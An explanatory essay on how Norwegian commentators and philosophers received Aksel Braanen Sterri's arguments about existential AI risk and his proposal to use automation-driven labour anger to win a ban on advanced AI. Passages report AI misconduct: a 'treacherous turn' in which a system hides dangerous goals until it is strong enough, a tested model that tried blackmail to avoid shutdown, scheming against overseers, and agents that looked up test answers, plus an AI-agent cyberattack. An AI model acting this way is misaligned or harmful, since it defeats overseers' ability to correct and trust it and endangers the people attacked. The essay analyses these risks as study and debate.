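# Norwegian reception and criticism of Aksel Braanen Sterri's arguments about AI risk

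## Who Sterri is and what he argues in Norway

Aksel Braanen Sterri is a Norwegian philosopher at the University of Oslo. He argues that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity, and that the world may need a lasting ban on developing it. Before he turned to philosophy, he worked for the Labour Party and edited the opinion pages of a national newspaper. By 2022 he had published his forecast of what AI will become, and his argument for a ban followed in 2025.

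### From party politics to practical ethics

Sterri studied political science at the University of Oslo, wrote a master's thesis on the welfare state and happiness, and headed the university's Students' Representative Council full-time for a year. According to his September 2022 CV, in 2012 and 2013 he was a trainee and analyst at the Labour Party and also headed a think tank, Progressiv. He then worked for two years as a political adviser and editor at *Store norske leksikon*, the national encyclopedia. In 2014 he published a book on how Labour could become the people's party again.

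He joined the newspaper *Dagbladet* in 2015 as a full-time columnist and editorial writer, edited its opinion pages in 2016, and wrote a monthly column until 2021. By then he was finishing a doctorate in philosophy at Oslo on what we owe to people who take part in delicate market transactions, according to his profile at the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. Although he favours a ban on advanced AI, he does not favour prohibitions in general. He has argued in academic journals that states should buy kidneys and that a ban on sex selection in India is unjustified.

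After his doctorate, Sterri researched the ethics of infectious disease at OsloMet, a university in Oslo, with stays at Oxford and Harvard. He worked on AI on the side, teaching technology ethics at Harvard, helping run a course on data analysis and machine learning in Oslo, and lecturing at Oxford in 2022 on "AI, Work, and Power".

### Existential risk, superintelligence and alignment

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, defines an existential catastrophe in the standard way, as one that either wipes out intelligent life from Earth or would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under the second part of this definition, people could survive an existential catastrophe and still lose nearly everything the future might have held.

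A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. LessWrong's *Superintelligence* quotes a definition of this kind that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 1997. The word has since entered official Norwegian usage. In December 2025, the Norwegian Board of Technology, a public advisory body, and the Norwegian Human Rights Institution published a joint report, *Superintelligence, Power and Human Rights*. It presents scenarios for 2030 in which companies, states, a global partnership or a mix of actors control such systems.

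Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Developers train a modern AI system until it behaves well in the cases they test, rather than writing those goals into it line by line. They then hope it will also behave well in cases they did not test.

### The argument in two premises

The framework that Sterri now works in comes from three other philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*. They reduce the case for existential risk from AI to two premises:

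1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

They use "extremely powerful" to mean capable of threatening humanity's survival. Since this definition already implies that such systems *could* destroy us, the second premise is about whether they *would*. The three count extinction and near-extinction as destruction, along with a future in which AI dominates so completely that people can no longer make meaningful choices about their own lives. They exclude a world in which AI holds political power but leaves people a good deal of personal freedom.

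The first premise is false if something stops AI from getting that far. This could be either a technical plateau, in which the science proves too hard, or a cultural plateau, in which humanity bans risky AI development and enforces the ban for a long time.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons not to rely on a technical plateau for safety. First, once AI systems are about as good as people at AI research, they can improve their successors, and each improvement speeds up the next. Second, danger may not require superintelligence. Millions of human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and of weapons could come into conflict with humans and win. Third, performance has so far risen predictably with the computing power used in training, and larger models have also gained abilities that smaller ones lacked.

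Sceptics answer that intelligence may be a bundle of separate skills, so that "more intelligent than humans overall" has no clear meaning. They add that planning may not emerge from making language models larger, and that developers may run out of human text to train on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the last two points bear on the next few decades, while their claim covers a few thousand years. This longer period makes the first premise much easier to accept, but less follows from it. Someone can accept that AI will become extremely powerful within three thousand years without accepting that it will happen in this century, and the shorter forecast is the one that would make a ban urgent.

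The second premise is false if extremely powerful systems arrive and humanity survives them. That could happen because alignment succeeds and the systems have no goals that lead them to destroy us, or because people reliably detect and disable any system that does have such goals. Cappelen and colleagues doubt both. They expect the goals of powerful systems to conflict with ours, since resources are scarce and people plan to keep AI under control, which a system with other goals has reason to resist. They doubt oversight because safeguards have to become more reliable as systems become more powerful, and there are limits to how reliable people can make anything.

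Technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight thus form four layers of protection, and humanity needs only one of them to hold. To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues take the layers in order and ask how likely each is to hold if all the earlier ones have failed. If those four probabilities are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the probability of destruction is

(1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *d*).

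With an even chance at every layer, the result is one in sixteen, or about 6 percent. Being 99 percent sure of any single layer brings it below 1 percent. The dispute is therefore over whether anyone is justified in being that confident about a layer, and Cappelen and colleagues think optimists are not. They acknowledge that their approach shifts the burden of proof to sceptics, who must now explain how humanity survives rather than just call the disaster stories speculative. That is a fair demand of someone who is certain all will be well, but it has less force against someone who merely thinks the probabilities are too uncertain to support drastic policy.

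In *Automation and Its Discontents* (2025), Sterri and Peder Skjelbred adopt this framework and spend little effort defending the two premises. They focus on how to bring about a cultural plateau. Most of the reasoning that a critic of the forecast would need to rebut is in the work of Cappelen and colleagues.

### What Sterri has written, and how his position moved

A search found no article by Sterri on AI risk in the Norwegian press, but the newspapers' archives were not searched individually, so such articles may well exist. The sources found were a blog post in English, a set of Norwegian slides, a submission to the government from the think tank where he worked, and his paper with Skjelbred.

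Sterri published the blog post *AI and the Transition Paradox* on 22 April 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released. He opened by forecasting that AI will become better and cheaper than humans at most tasks, "not too far in the future", and called this the most important development in human history. The danger he described was a world without work. AI would create enormous wealth, but employers would have little use for ordinary people's labour, and people would lose their main income along with the meaning, mastery, belonging and status that a job gives them. This is close to the first premise, but the second is absent from his statement of the problem, which is how humanity can live well alongside machines that do everything better.

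On 21 September 2023, Sterri spoke about sustainable machine learning at SINTEF, a large Norwegian research institute. In his slides, *Bærekraftig maskinlæring*, Sterri (2023) introduced himself as *fagsjef*, roughly head of policy research, at the newly started Senter for langsiktig politikk (Centre for Long-Term Policy), a think tank now called Langsikt. He listed various forms of AI risk among the things he worked on. The slides don't show when he started working at the think tank or when he left.

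Most of the talk was about energy. He told the audience that AI used about 0.2 percent of the world's electricity, and that if the explosive growth in computing continued, AI would by 2030 need between 17 and 267 percent of the world's total electricity use at the time of the talk. He did not treat this as a prediction. He said growth might slow, new hardware might be much more efficient, or AI might prove so valuable that people would pay for extreme amounts of power.

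He then tested four rules for deciding which uses of machine learning are defensible, and settled on a carbon tax combined with green subsidies. One of the rules he did not choose bears on his later views. Norway's national transport plan ranks projects by their benefit to society, and Sterri asked whether the state could do the same with machine learning, putting the most useful projects first and stopping those of little use. He saw it as a further advantage that the state could block projects that carried a considerable risk of serious harm to society. But he objected that officials would struggle to define social benefit, let alone measure it, and that companies would lobby them. He also thought the paperwork would delay new technology, which was possibly a serious drawback.

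He sided with the objections for machine learning in general, but concluded that there were separate reasons to control the most powerful models and that the transport-plan approach might be useful for them after all. The proposal is modest, and he qualifies it with a "perhaps", but this is the earliest of these texts in which he wants the state to be able to stop some AI development outright.

### What Langsikt asked of the government

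On 30 November 2023, Senter for langsiktig politikk's *Innspill til ny nasjonal digitaliseringsstrategi* set out what the think tank wanted from Norway's new national digital strategy. The submission names no authors, so it is evidence of the views of Sterri's employer and only indirectly of his own. One of its notes does cite his 2022 blog post for the claim that AI may cause a difficult economic transition.

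The think tank started from a gap. Developers had made progress mostly by adding data and computing power, without learning much more about how their models worked, and the models had grown more capable faster than anyone had come to understand them. It sorted the resulting dangers into three kinds:

- *Misuse*, when malicious people use AI for cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, surveillance or manipulation.
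- *Accidents*, when AI systems behave in ways nobody intended, for example in critical infrastructure or in nuclear weapons systems.
- *Structural problems*, such as discrimination, economic upheaval, loss of trust in democracy, and races between states or companies.

The think tank said that all three would grow as AI became more powerful, and that many experts feared very serious consequences for humanity if systems became highly capable before anyone could make them safe. The submission thus gives existential risk about a sentence, alongside discrimination and strained labour markets.

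Langsikt made many requests, most of them administrative. It wanted the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency to become a centre of AI expertise, and the Data Protection Authority to have a wider mandate and more expertise if it was to supervise algorithms. It asked for a register of high-risk AI systems and another of AI accidents, with public investigations of serious accidents modelled on those for transport accidents. It also wanted stronger cyber defences and a government-appointed commission on how AI would affect national security.

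The think tank asked the government to steer its "AI billion", new public money for AI research, towards understanding models and making them safe. It also wanted a new innovation centre for sensitive technologies and a law making clear which harms developers must answer for, so that courts could hold them strictly liable, without proof of fault. It said Norway should appoint a global ambassador for AI, set up an AI unit in the foreign ministry, and have a clear position on international AI safety ready for a United Nations summit in 2024. It urged Norway to join discussions of existing proposals, including an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency and controls on access to computing power, without endorsing any one design.

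Langsikt wrote that most uses of AI carry low risk, and it did not call for a ban. It wanted researchers to have easier access to Norwegian health data. It also raised the possibility of a market in which people could be paid for their data, an idea Sterri was then developing for a book chapter with the economist Glen Weyl. The think tank has continued to support both governing AI and using it. Its managing director, Eirik Mofoss, discussed its Ten AI Commandments in *Can we still shape the future of AI?* (2026), an interview with the Association of Nordic Engineers (ANE). They are modelled on the Ten Oil Commandments of 1971, and the comparison treats AI as a valuable resource that a country should manage well.

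Sterri's position has changed. In the 2025 paper, he and Skjelbred write that humanity may need more than gradual reform and technical safety work, and they look for a way to win support for a lasting ban on advanced AI research. Unemployment already worried him in 2022, but now he and Skjelbred argue that public anger over it could bring about the ban. They still say that reliable alignment or control would be much better than a blanket ban, and they count temporary moratoria as bans. Throughout, Sterri has expected AI to overtake people at most work.

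### Who has answered him

The search found no reply in the Norwegian press that names Sterri. Norwegians who have criticised the same thesis without mentioning him were not answering him. The one exchange that turned up took place in English, in the academic journal *Philosophy of AI*, which had invited replies to *AI Survival Stories*:

- **2025:** Sterri and Skjelbred respond to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne.
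- **Later, undated:** Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply to each of the critics in the journal's volume, very probably including Sterri and Skjelbred.

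## Sterri's case for a ban on advanced AI, and its weak points

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred start from the possibility that humanity needs a lasting ban on advanced AI research, and ask how anyone could bring one about. Their answer is to let AI take people's jobs quickly and then turn the resulting anger against AI development. The paper appeared in December 2025 in the first volume of *Philosophy of AI*. In *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of "Philosophy of AI"*, the journal's co-editor Löhr (2025) lists it as one of four responses to *AI Survival Stories*, which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had published in the journal in June. Cappelen and colleagues answered all four on 25 December.

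### How preventing accidents could raise the risk

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne see three obstacles to a ban. Decision-makers do not agree that AI threatens humanity. Governments and companies strongly want the benefits of advanced AI. And AI development is a race, so anyone who drops out gives up the rewards while rivals go on creating the danger. It is also unclear what to ban. A rule against anything more powerful than today's systems would be vague, but a precise rule might have to outlaw all machine learning, or even programming languages. Governments could enforce a ban through treaties like those on chemical weapons, or by controlling the scarce chips needed to train large models.

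Accidents could help with two of these obstacles. A bad one might convince people that AI is dangerous and give rival governments an obvious point to agree on. But most safety work aims to prevent accidents. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this hidden drawback with a story. Developers build a system capable of destroying a small city, and a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes in AI development. Some years later, the labs release a stronger system that gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

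In an invented example where a ban removes the risk completely, the total risk is the chance that there is no ban multiplied by the risk without one.

| | Chance of a ban | Risk if there is no ban | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without accident prevention | 40% | 20% | 0.6 × 20% = 12% |
| With accident prevention | 10% | 15% | 0.9 × 15% = 13.5% |

In this example, prevention makes AI safer if it isn't banned, but the total risk still goes up. Small changes to the numbers reverse the result. Prevention would be the better choice if it cut the risk without a ban to 13 percent, for a total of 11.7 percent, or if it lowered the chance of a ban only to 25 percent, for a total of 11.25 percent. The example also ignores the people the accidents themselves would kill. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the effect is hard to estimate, and that their argument does not mean people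 should let any particular accident happen.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a related argument in *AI Safety* that does not depend on a ban. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. Similarly, they argue, safety measures may postpone the first serious AI failure until the systems are more powerful and the damage is worse. This assumes that a serious failure is inevitable, which the argument about bans does not. They present their argument as a puzzle, in which the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is hard to believe.

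Sterri and Skjelbred find the argument about bans intuitively appealing, and they mention another way safety work could backfire. Developers often align a model by having people compare its answers, then adjusting it towards the answers people prefer. This technique arguably also made AI reliable enough to sell, and so may have sped up development. Sterri and Skjelbred still see considerable value in preventing accidents, because it lets societies enjoy the benefits of AI, and learning to prevent small accidents may teach people something about preventing large ones.

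### Three objections to waiting for an accident

Cappelen and colleagues prefer accident leveraging, a strategy in which safety advocates work to turn an accident or a near miss into a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred raise three objections to it.

The first objection is moral. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never proposed causing accidents, only putting more effort into what happens after one, and they deny that this amounts to allowing accidents in any morally relevant sense. That answers part of the objection. But they also wrote in *AI Survival Stories* that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer making developers liable for damage over requiring a licence beforehand, and they noted that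 liability is less likely to prevent accidents. Someone who chose liability for that reason would be accepting more accidents to get a ban, which is what Sterri and Skjelbred object to.

Accidents can also be explained away. If an AI system kills a few people, the companies that profit from it can blame a technical glitch and promise a fix. If it nearly destroys humanity, it may be too late to control the technology. A useful warning shot has to fall somewhere between the two. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had already conceded much of this, since they think an accident would have to be large, clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard to blame on something a developer could tweak. In their historical examples, the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships and nuclear accidents made reactors much harder to build, but cars kill more than a million people a year and no country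 has given them up. Where accidents did curb a technology, the effect has not lasted anything like a thousand years, and a ban on dangerous AI would have to last for several thousand.

Finally, the warning shots may never come. A system with dangerous goals might behave well until it is strong enough to win, a possibility that Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". Accident leveraging would then have no accidents to use. Sterri and Skjelbred consider this the biggest problem with the strategy, and they are probably right, since campaigning cannot solve it. It is less clear how likely such a turn is. Replying to another critic, Cappelen and colleagues cite tests in which models schemed against their overseers, including one that tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. So models have shown some warning signs while still too weak to do much harm. Those signs did not lead to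 a ban, however, and a strategy that depends on public alarm needs more than bad test results.

### From lost jobs to a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred's alternative is automation leveraging. In this scenario, AI replaces workers in many sectors faster than they can find other work. The job losses anger people, as they angered the Luddites, the English textile workers who fought the new machinery of the Industrial Revolution. Labour movements take up the cause and coordinate across borders, and governments come under enough pressure to sign and enforce a global ban on frontier AI research. The workers are trying to save their jobs, but the ban also protects against extinction.

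They see several advantages over waiting for accidents. Mass unemployment is hard to dismiss as a glitch, and it matters to people who have never thought about AI safety. They expect unions to join first, but also hope for support from employers' organisations and owners of small and medium-sized businesses if rapid automation threatens them too. Labour movements may also be better at organising across countries than a small elite of AI safety organisations.

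The case for the plan depends on how fast automation happens. Economists disagree about what automation does to jobs and wages in the long run, but Sterri and Skjelbred argue that rapid automation would hurt people whatever the long-run effect, because they need time to look for work and to retrain. Some may not even try to retrain if they expect AI to be doing the new job before they finish the course, which Sterri and Skjelbred call "anticipatory helplessness".

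Slow automation would fail to produce a movement because it would be easier to live with. New kinds of work would have time to appear, and politicians could calm protest with small concessions. Workers who lost their jobs one at a time might blame themselves for not keeping their skills up to date, instead of seeing that the same thing was happening to everyone.

Sterri and Skjelbred accept that, in the short run, their strategy may mean supporting faster automation and opposing measures that protect workers from its effects, such as labour protections, taxes on the use of AI, and income transfers like a universal basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write.

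Workers who fear for their jobs have a reason to stop employers from using AI, but much less reason to stop laboratories from studying it. Sterri and Skjelbred say little about this weakness in their argument, although only a ban on research would protect humanity in the way they want. They acknowledge that a ban on deployment would probably not prevent research into dangerous systems. Yet a labour movement could settle for such a ban, or for job guarantees or generous compensation. Safety advocates would have to persuade it to ask for more, which brings back some of the difficulty that the strategy was supposed to avoid.

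### What they say to their critics

Sterri and Skjelbred grant that their strategy is ethically dubious, but they think it better than accident leveraging, which they place closer to terrorism. They discuss several objections to their strategy, beginning with the harm to workers. People usually accept automation even when it costs jobs, they argue, because it makes almost everyone better off in the long run. The standard view in business ethics is that a firm may replace workers with machines when that is profitable, as long as it treats the workers properly, for example by giving due notice.

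This is a reasonable defence of a firm that automates, but a much weaker one of an activist who campaigns against income support to make the unemployed angrier, because the activist's plan relies on their hardship, which for the firm is only a side effect. It is also awkward to appeal to long-run benefits while hoping to freeze the technology, possibly before most of those benefits arrive.

Another objection is that mass unemployment could itself increase existential risk, and they describe three ways it might:

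- *Misuse:* more skilled people would be out of work, and some of them might be willing to use AI to commit atrocities.
- *Authoritarianism:* economic instability could bring fascist or authoritarian movements to power, and such governments would be less likely to cooperate on a ban.
- *Conflict:* instability within countries and tension between them could make nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely.

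They do not deny any of this, but they argue that the obvious alternative, slowing automation down, is worse. The attempt would probably fail, because it is hard to build a coalition against AI before workers feel threatened. If it succeeded, investors could keep funding research while they worked to get round the restrictions or turn the public against them. The models would keep improving, and the temptation to use them would grow. When the restrictions gave way, companies would release very capable systems all at once, with less real-world testing and a much sharper rise in unemployment than under gradual automation.

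That argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Sterri and Skjelbred oppose slowing automation on the grounds that gradual deployment is safer than a sudden shock, but their own strategy needs a shock. They want enough automation to alarm workers, but not so much that society falls into chaos or dictatorship. They think this balance may not be hard to find for now, because businesses have adopted AI slowly and pushing for more automation may remain the right course for a considerable time. They do not explain how anyone would know when to stop, or how anyone could then slow the process down.

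Sterri and Skjelbred leave one problem open. People who had done nothing to prevent automation, or had even helped it along, would struggle to lead workers against AI. The safety community would therefore have to split up, with some people speeding up automation and others building alliances with labour. Sterri and Skjelbred do not know whether anyone could coordinate this without the public finding out, and if the public did find out, the plan would undermine itself. Unions would be unlikely to trust people whose allies had campaigned against unemployment relief. The plan is already public, because the two described it in an open-access journal.

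They also say a ban led by labour could extend to alignment research, if workers came to see it as a step towards the systems that would replace them. In the best case, workers would leave the research alone, and the most capable systems would stay frozen until alignment was good enough for governments to lift the ban safely.

### Whether the anger would cross borders

Cappelen and colleagues call the proposal a very interesting hypothesis, but they doubt it for several reasons. They quote a sentence that does not appear in the published paper, so they were probably responding to an earlier draft.

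They know of no good example of labour unrest that led to a permanent ban on automation in any field. It usually causes delays, and the Luddites lost. The nearest they come to an exception is New Jersey, where a law they trace to worries about automation still bars drivers from pumping their own petrol. That example does little to support Sterri and Skjelbred's case, because keeping petrol attendants has only a modest cost for drivers, while a country that gave up advanced AI might lose a great deal of wealth and military power.

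Cappelen and colleagues also point out that angry workers put pressure on their own governments. Unrest in Europe might lead to a European ban, but it would do little to change policy in the United States or China, and any country that kept developing AI could expect its economy to grow faster. Sterri and Skjelbred answer in the published text that labour movements would have reason to act together if AI destroyed jobs everywhere at about the same time, or if workers in countries that lagged behind could see what was coming. This is possible, but it requires unemployment to rise in many countries at once and governments to listen. Workers in China have no independent unions through which to demand a ban. The objection that workers' pressure is national is the most damaging in the reply, because the ban has to be global to work.

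Rapid automation might also make a ban harder to achieve, because AI becomes harder to remove as an economy comes to depend on it. Cappelen and colleagues do not know whether this would outweigh the extra public support for a ban, and they see no easy way to test the hypothesis. A ban on further research would let companies keep the systems they already had, so the objection is weaker against such a ban than against an attempt to remove AI.

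### Whether it would come in time

The last objection Sterri and Skjelbred consider is that the backlash may come too late. Many things slow the use of AI in the economy, but fewer slow the development of dangerous models. A laboratory could therefore build a system that threatens humanity while most people still have their jobs.

They reply that advanced models cost enormous sums, and that investors will stop paying unless they expect a profit. So companies have to launch useful products along the way to show that the next investment will pay off. If so, rapid automation may well come before models that could destroy humanity.

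The evidence from late 2026 gives this reply little support. In 2025, Sterri and Skjelbred wrote that the best models could already partly replace people in much knowledge work, and they cited a score of 38 percent by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of extremely difficult questions from many disciplines. Yet unemployment in the United States was 4.0 percent in November 2026 (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

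The labour market was weaker than that figure suggests. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment fell because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. But there was no sign of the sudden mass displacement that the strategy depends on. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. Rainey even credited AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs.

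The inference from these sources is tentative, and none of them discusses Sterri and Skjelbred. The two never said when the job losses would come, and they think a well-founded expectation of losing one's job could be enough to mobilise people. Still, the figures show a gap in their reply. Investors need to expect profits, but a company can promise profits for years without putting many people out of work.

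Their best evidence concerns young workers. They cited *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) as a sign that automation was arguably already under way. In that paper, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a marked relative decline in employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. Such a decline may still do little to start a mass movement. If it comes mainly from employers hiring fewer beginners, many of those affected haven't lost a job to be angry about and have no union to join. They are also likely to blame themselves, and Sterri and Skjelbred expect slow automation to defuse protest in this way.

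Opposition to AI has grown without mass unemployment. In Britain, LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) described a backlash in April over data centres, copyright and child safety, before the biggest disruption from AI had arrived. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI, according to an article critical of the bill in the magazine *Reason* in November.

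The timing of the bill suggests that politicians will propose a ban before millions of people lose their jobs. If so, there is less reason to speed up automation or oppose help for the unemployed, the hardest parts of the strategy to defend. The bill is much weaker evidence about whether a ban can pass. It has not become law, and in November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Mass unemployment might still supply the missing votes.

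## Whether the warnings are alarmist

A ban on AI is unnecessary if AI cannot threaten humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who answered Sterri by name, agree with him that AI can threaten humanity. The Norwegians who doubt this did not name him and were answering other people, including a popular science author, two people from the AI company Anthropic, and Donald Trump.

The charge of alarmism is familiar in Norway. The research institute Norsk Regnesentral lists an appearance on the broadcaster NRK titled *Bør vi frykte en KI-basert superintelligens, eller er dette bare alarmisme?* ("Should we fear an AI-based superintelligence, or is this just alarmism?"). Most people in Norway see AI as an existential threat, according to a study described in OsloMet's *An out-of-control race*, though some may not mean extinction by that.

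The critics claim that machines do not think, that superintelligence does not exist, and that catastrophe is not near. These claims could all be true without refuting the argument Sterri adopts, which is that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. To refute it, a critic has to show that the systems will never be capable enough, that they will not pursue anything that leads to our destruction, or that people will be able to stop them.

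### Machines that compute

Bjørnar Tessem, a professor at the University of Bergen, made the first claim in an op-ed in the business newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv*. The English version, *Machines Don't Think, They Compute*, mentions a Google engineer who claimed "last year" that a program was conscious. Blake Lemoine made that claim in 2022, so the op-ed dates from 2023. It probably appeared in October, because the notice about Tessem comes last in the University of Bergen's *News archive for AI at Infomedia*, where October is the oldest month.

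He was answering two researchers, Inga Strümke and Professor Jill Walker Rettberg. He thought Strümke's book *Maskiner som tenker* (*Machines That Think*) was sober, but he disliked its title and the evil eye on its cover, which reminded him of the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He also objected to Rettberg calling ChatGPT a compulsive liar on NRK's website.

Tessem argued that ChatGPT runs on machines that do arithmetic, test values and jump between instructions. It calculates one word at a time from the words before it, with no plan for the whole text. In his view, evolution gave the brain's neurons the goal of keeping the organism alive, whereas the engineers who design AI algorithms define the goals. He concluded that these systems have no intentions, malevolent or otherwise, and that the metaphor of thinking machines causes unnecessary anxiety. He accepted that AI might need regulation.

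Most of this criticism does not address the two premises. A chess program only computes, and it still beats the world champion. In their December 2025 report on superintelligence, the Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) and the Norwegian Human Rights Institution (NIM) likewise write that scientists do not agree on whether machines can be conscious, but that neither general intelligence nor superintelligence requires consciousness.

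Tessem's remark about goals is more relevant. If engineers chose a powerful system's goals, alignment would be easy and the second premise would probably be false. But engineers choose only the training process, and Senter for langsiktig politikk pointed out in 2023 that people understand this process much better than the models it produces. Cappelen and colleagues cite a model that tried to blackmail its supervisor, and its engineers had presumably not chosen the goal it was following.

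Yann LeCun, until recently Meta's head of AI, has a better version of the argument, which Teknologirådet and NIM summarise. He says that people want power because of how they evolved, and that intelligence alone does not bring that desire. This removes one reason to expect machines to seek power, but Cappelen and colleagues rely on a different one. They argue that a system whose goals conflict with ours has reason to resist attempts to control it, whether or not it evolved.

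The complaint about language was still being made in September 2026, when a blog post from Nord universitet, *Viktigheten av presisjon i KI-debatten*, described ChatGPT and its competitors as statistical text generators and warned against words like "understand" and "think". The post also made a more useful point, that "AI" covers everything from spam filters to visions of general intelligence, and that people who use the word for all of these lose sight of how much the risks differ. Sterri's warning concerns only the most advanced systems, so the distinction helps readers understand his argument but gives them no new reason to think it wrong.

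### Whether superintelligence exists, and how far off it is

In September 2026, US President Trump renamed artificial intelligence "superintelligence" and ordered the federal government to use the new term in official documents. In response, Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, told kode24, a Norwegian news site for programmers, that superintelligence does not exist today (Rognsvåg, 2026, *Ut mot Trumps KI-omdøping*).

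He defines general AI as AI that matches people at everything they can do, and superintelligence as AI that outperforms them at all of it, including building new AI. By that standard, he is right about today's systems. But he also said we may get general intelligence and then perhaps superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could quickly produce more and better AI. Cappelen and colleagues give the same kind of self-improvement as a reason to accept their first premise.

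His definition of superintelligence is also very demanding. A system that was far better than any person at hacking, biology and persuasion, but bad at repairing a bicycle, would not meet it and could still be extremely dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues think even millions of human-level systems might be enough to pose such a danger. The absence of superintelligence is therefore only modestly reassuring, and a critic who calls the warnings alarmist would also have to argue that dangerous systems are impossible or a long way off.

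Lars Erlend Leganger, a physicist and director at the consultancy PwC, considered whether the warnings are alarmist in a Norwegian magazine for auditors. In *AI-etikk vs. AI-sikkerhet* (2023), he pointed out that superintelligence depends on many uncertain conditions. Nobody knows how much data and computing power it would take, how fast computing power will grow, or whether today's methods have a ceiling.

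He illustrated the problem with a simple model in which intelligence means the ability to do AI research. A researcher at level 2, whether a person or a machine, gets twice as much done as one at level 1. What happens next depends on how much harder the research becomes:

| Work needed at level 2, compared with level 1 | Time it takes a level-2 researcher |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | The same |
| Four times as much | Twice as long |
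| Eight times as much | Four times as long |

AI that improves itself could soon surpass people if AI research gets harder only slowly. But if it gets harder fast enough, each advance takes longer than the last, even though the researchers keep getting better. Leganger concluded that people could calculate almost any answer, from never to very soon, and that there were many strong opinions but little evidence about how quickly the research gets harder.

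This is a good objection to anyone who gives a confident date. It also gives some reason to doubt the first premise, because conditions that are each likely can be unlikely to all hold. Ten independent conditions, each with an 80 percent chance of holding, would all hold only about 11 percent of the time. But Leganger puts no numbers on his conditions, and Cappelen and colleagues allow thousands of years for AI to meet them.

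Experts disagree about the timing too. Teknologirådet and NIM cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who estimated a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at most kinds of task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047, if development continued at the same pace. They also cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology and expect practical obstacles to slow its adoption. Slow adoption would give society time to adapt, but it would not necessarily stop a laboratory from building a dangerous model.

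### What the systems can already do

Tessem predicted in 2023 that growth in AI would gradually slow, because transistors can only get so small, energy and materials are limited, and some things cannot be computed at all. Those limits are real, but he gave no reason to think AI would reach them before it became dangerous.

Progress has been fast so far. Teknologirådet and NIM cite measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a person. GPT-3 managed tasks of about 15 seconds in 2020, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed tasks of about an hour in 2025. By then, the length had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. According to Trong-Johansen (2026), in *Inga Strümke*, Strümke said in July 2026 that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, were far better than most master's students.

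Test scores can exaggerate what a model can do. Teknologirådet and NIM also describe a study in which researchers ran more than 21,000 tests on nine agent models. Some models looked up the answers online instead of doing the test, and some booked flights with the wrong credit card.

An attack on real organisations is harder to dismiss. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese hackers had used its models against technology companies, financial institutions and public bodies in Western countries. Teknologirådet and NIM describe the attack as the first known large-scale cyberattack in which AI agents worked without significant human involvement.

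An attack of this kind takes many steps that depend on one another, and AI agents carried out most of it. This suggests that little can be concluded about AI's limits from Tessem's description of word-by-word calculation. One attack cannot settle how far AI will go, however, and the slowdown he predicted may still come.

The hackers had still given the models the task, so the attack is evidence of what AI can do when someone sets it a goal. That supports the first premise, but it is almost no evidence of whether such systems would attack anyone on their own initiative.

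Extinction would also take much more than a break-in. A hostile system would have to keep running while people tried to shut it down, and find a way to kill people everywhere, including those who do not depend on computers. The hackers' models did neither. The attack makes it harder to argue that AI will always be too weak to be dangerous, but the probability of extinction remains a matter of judgement.

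### Extinction within ten years

Three Norwegian experts told the technology site Digi.no on 17 September 2026 whether they thought AI could wipe us out. Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with human lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, then put the risk of extinction over the next decade at more than 10 percent.

Michael Riegler, a professor of AI at OsloMet, told the site that, judging by what we have seen so far, he did not believe in an extinction event (Resvoll, 2026, *Kan KI utslette oss?*). He argued that the predictions rest on weak data, vary enormously, and often come from people without expertise in the areas that AI is supposed to threaten. He said that specialists in those areas do not necessarily share the fears, and that within an AI bubble the same people judge both what the technology can do and what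 will follow from it.

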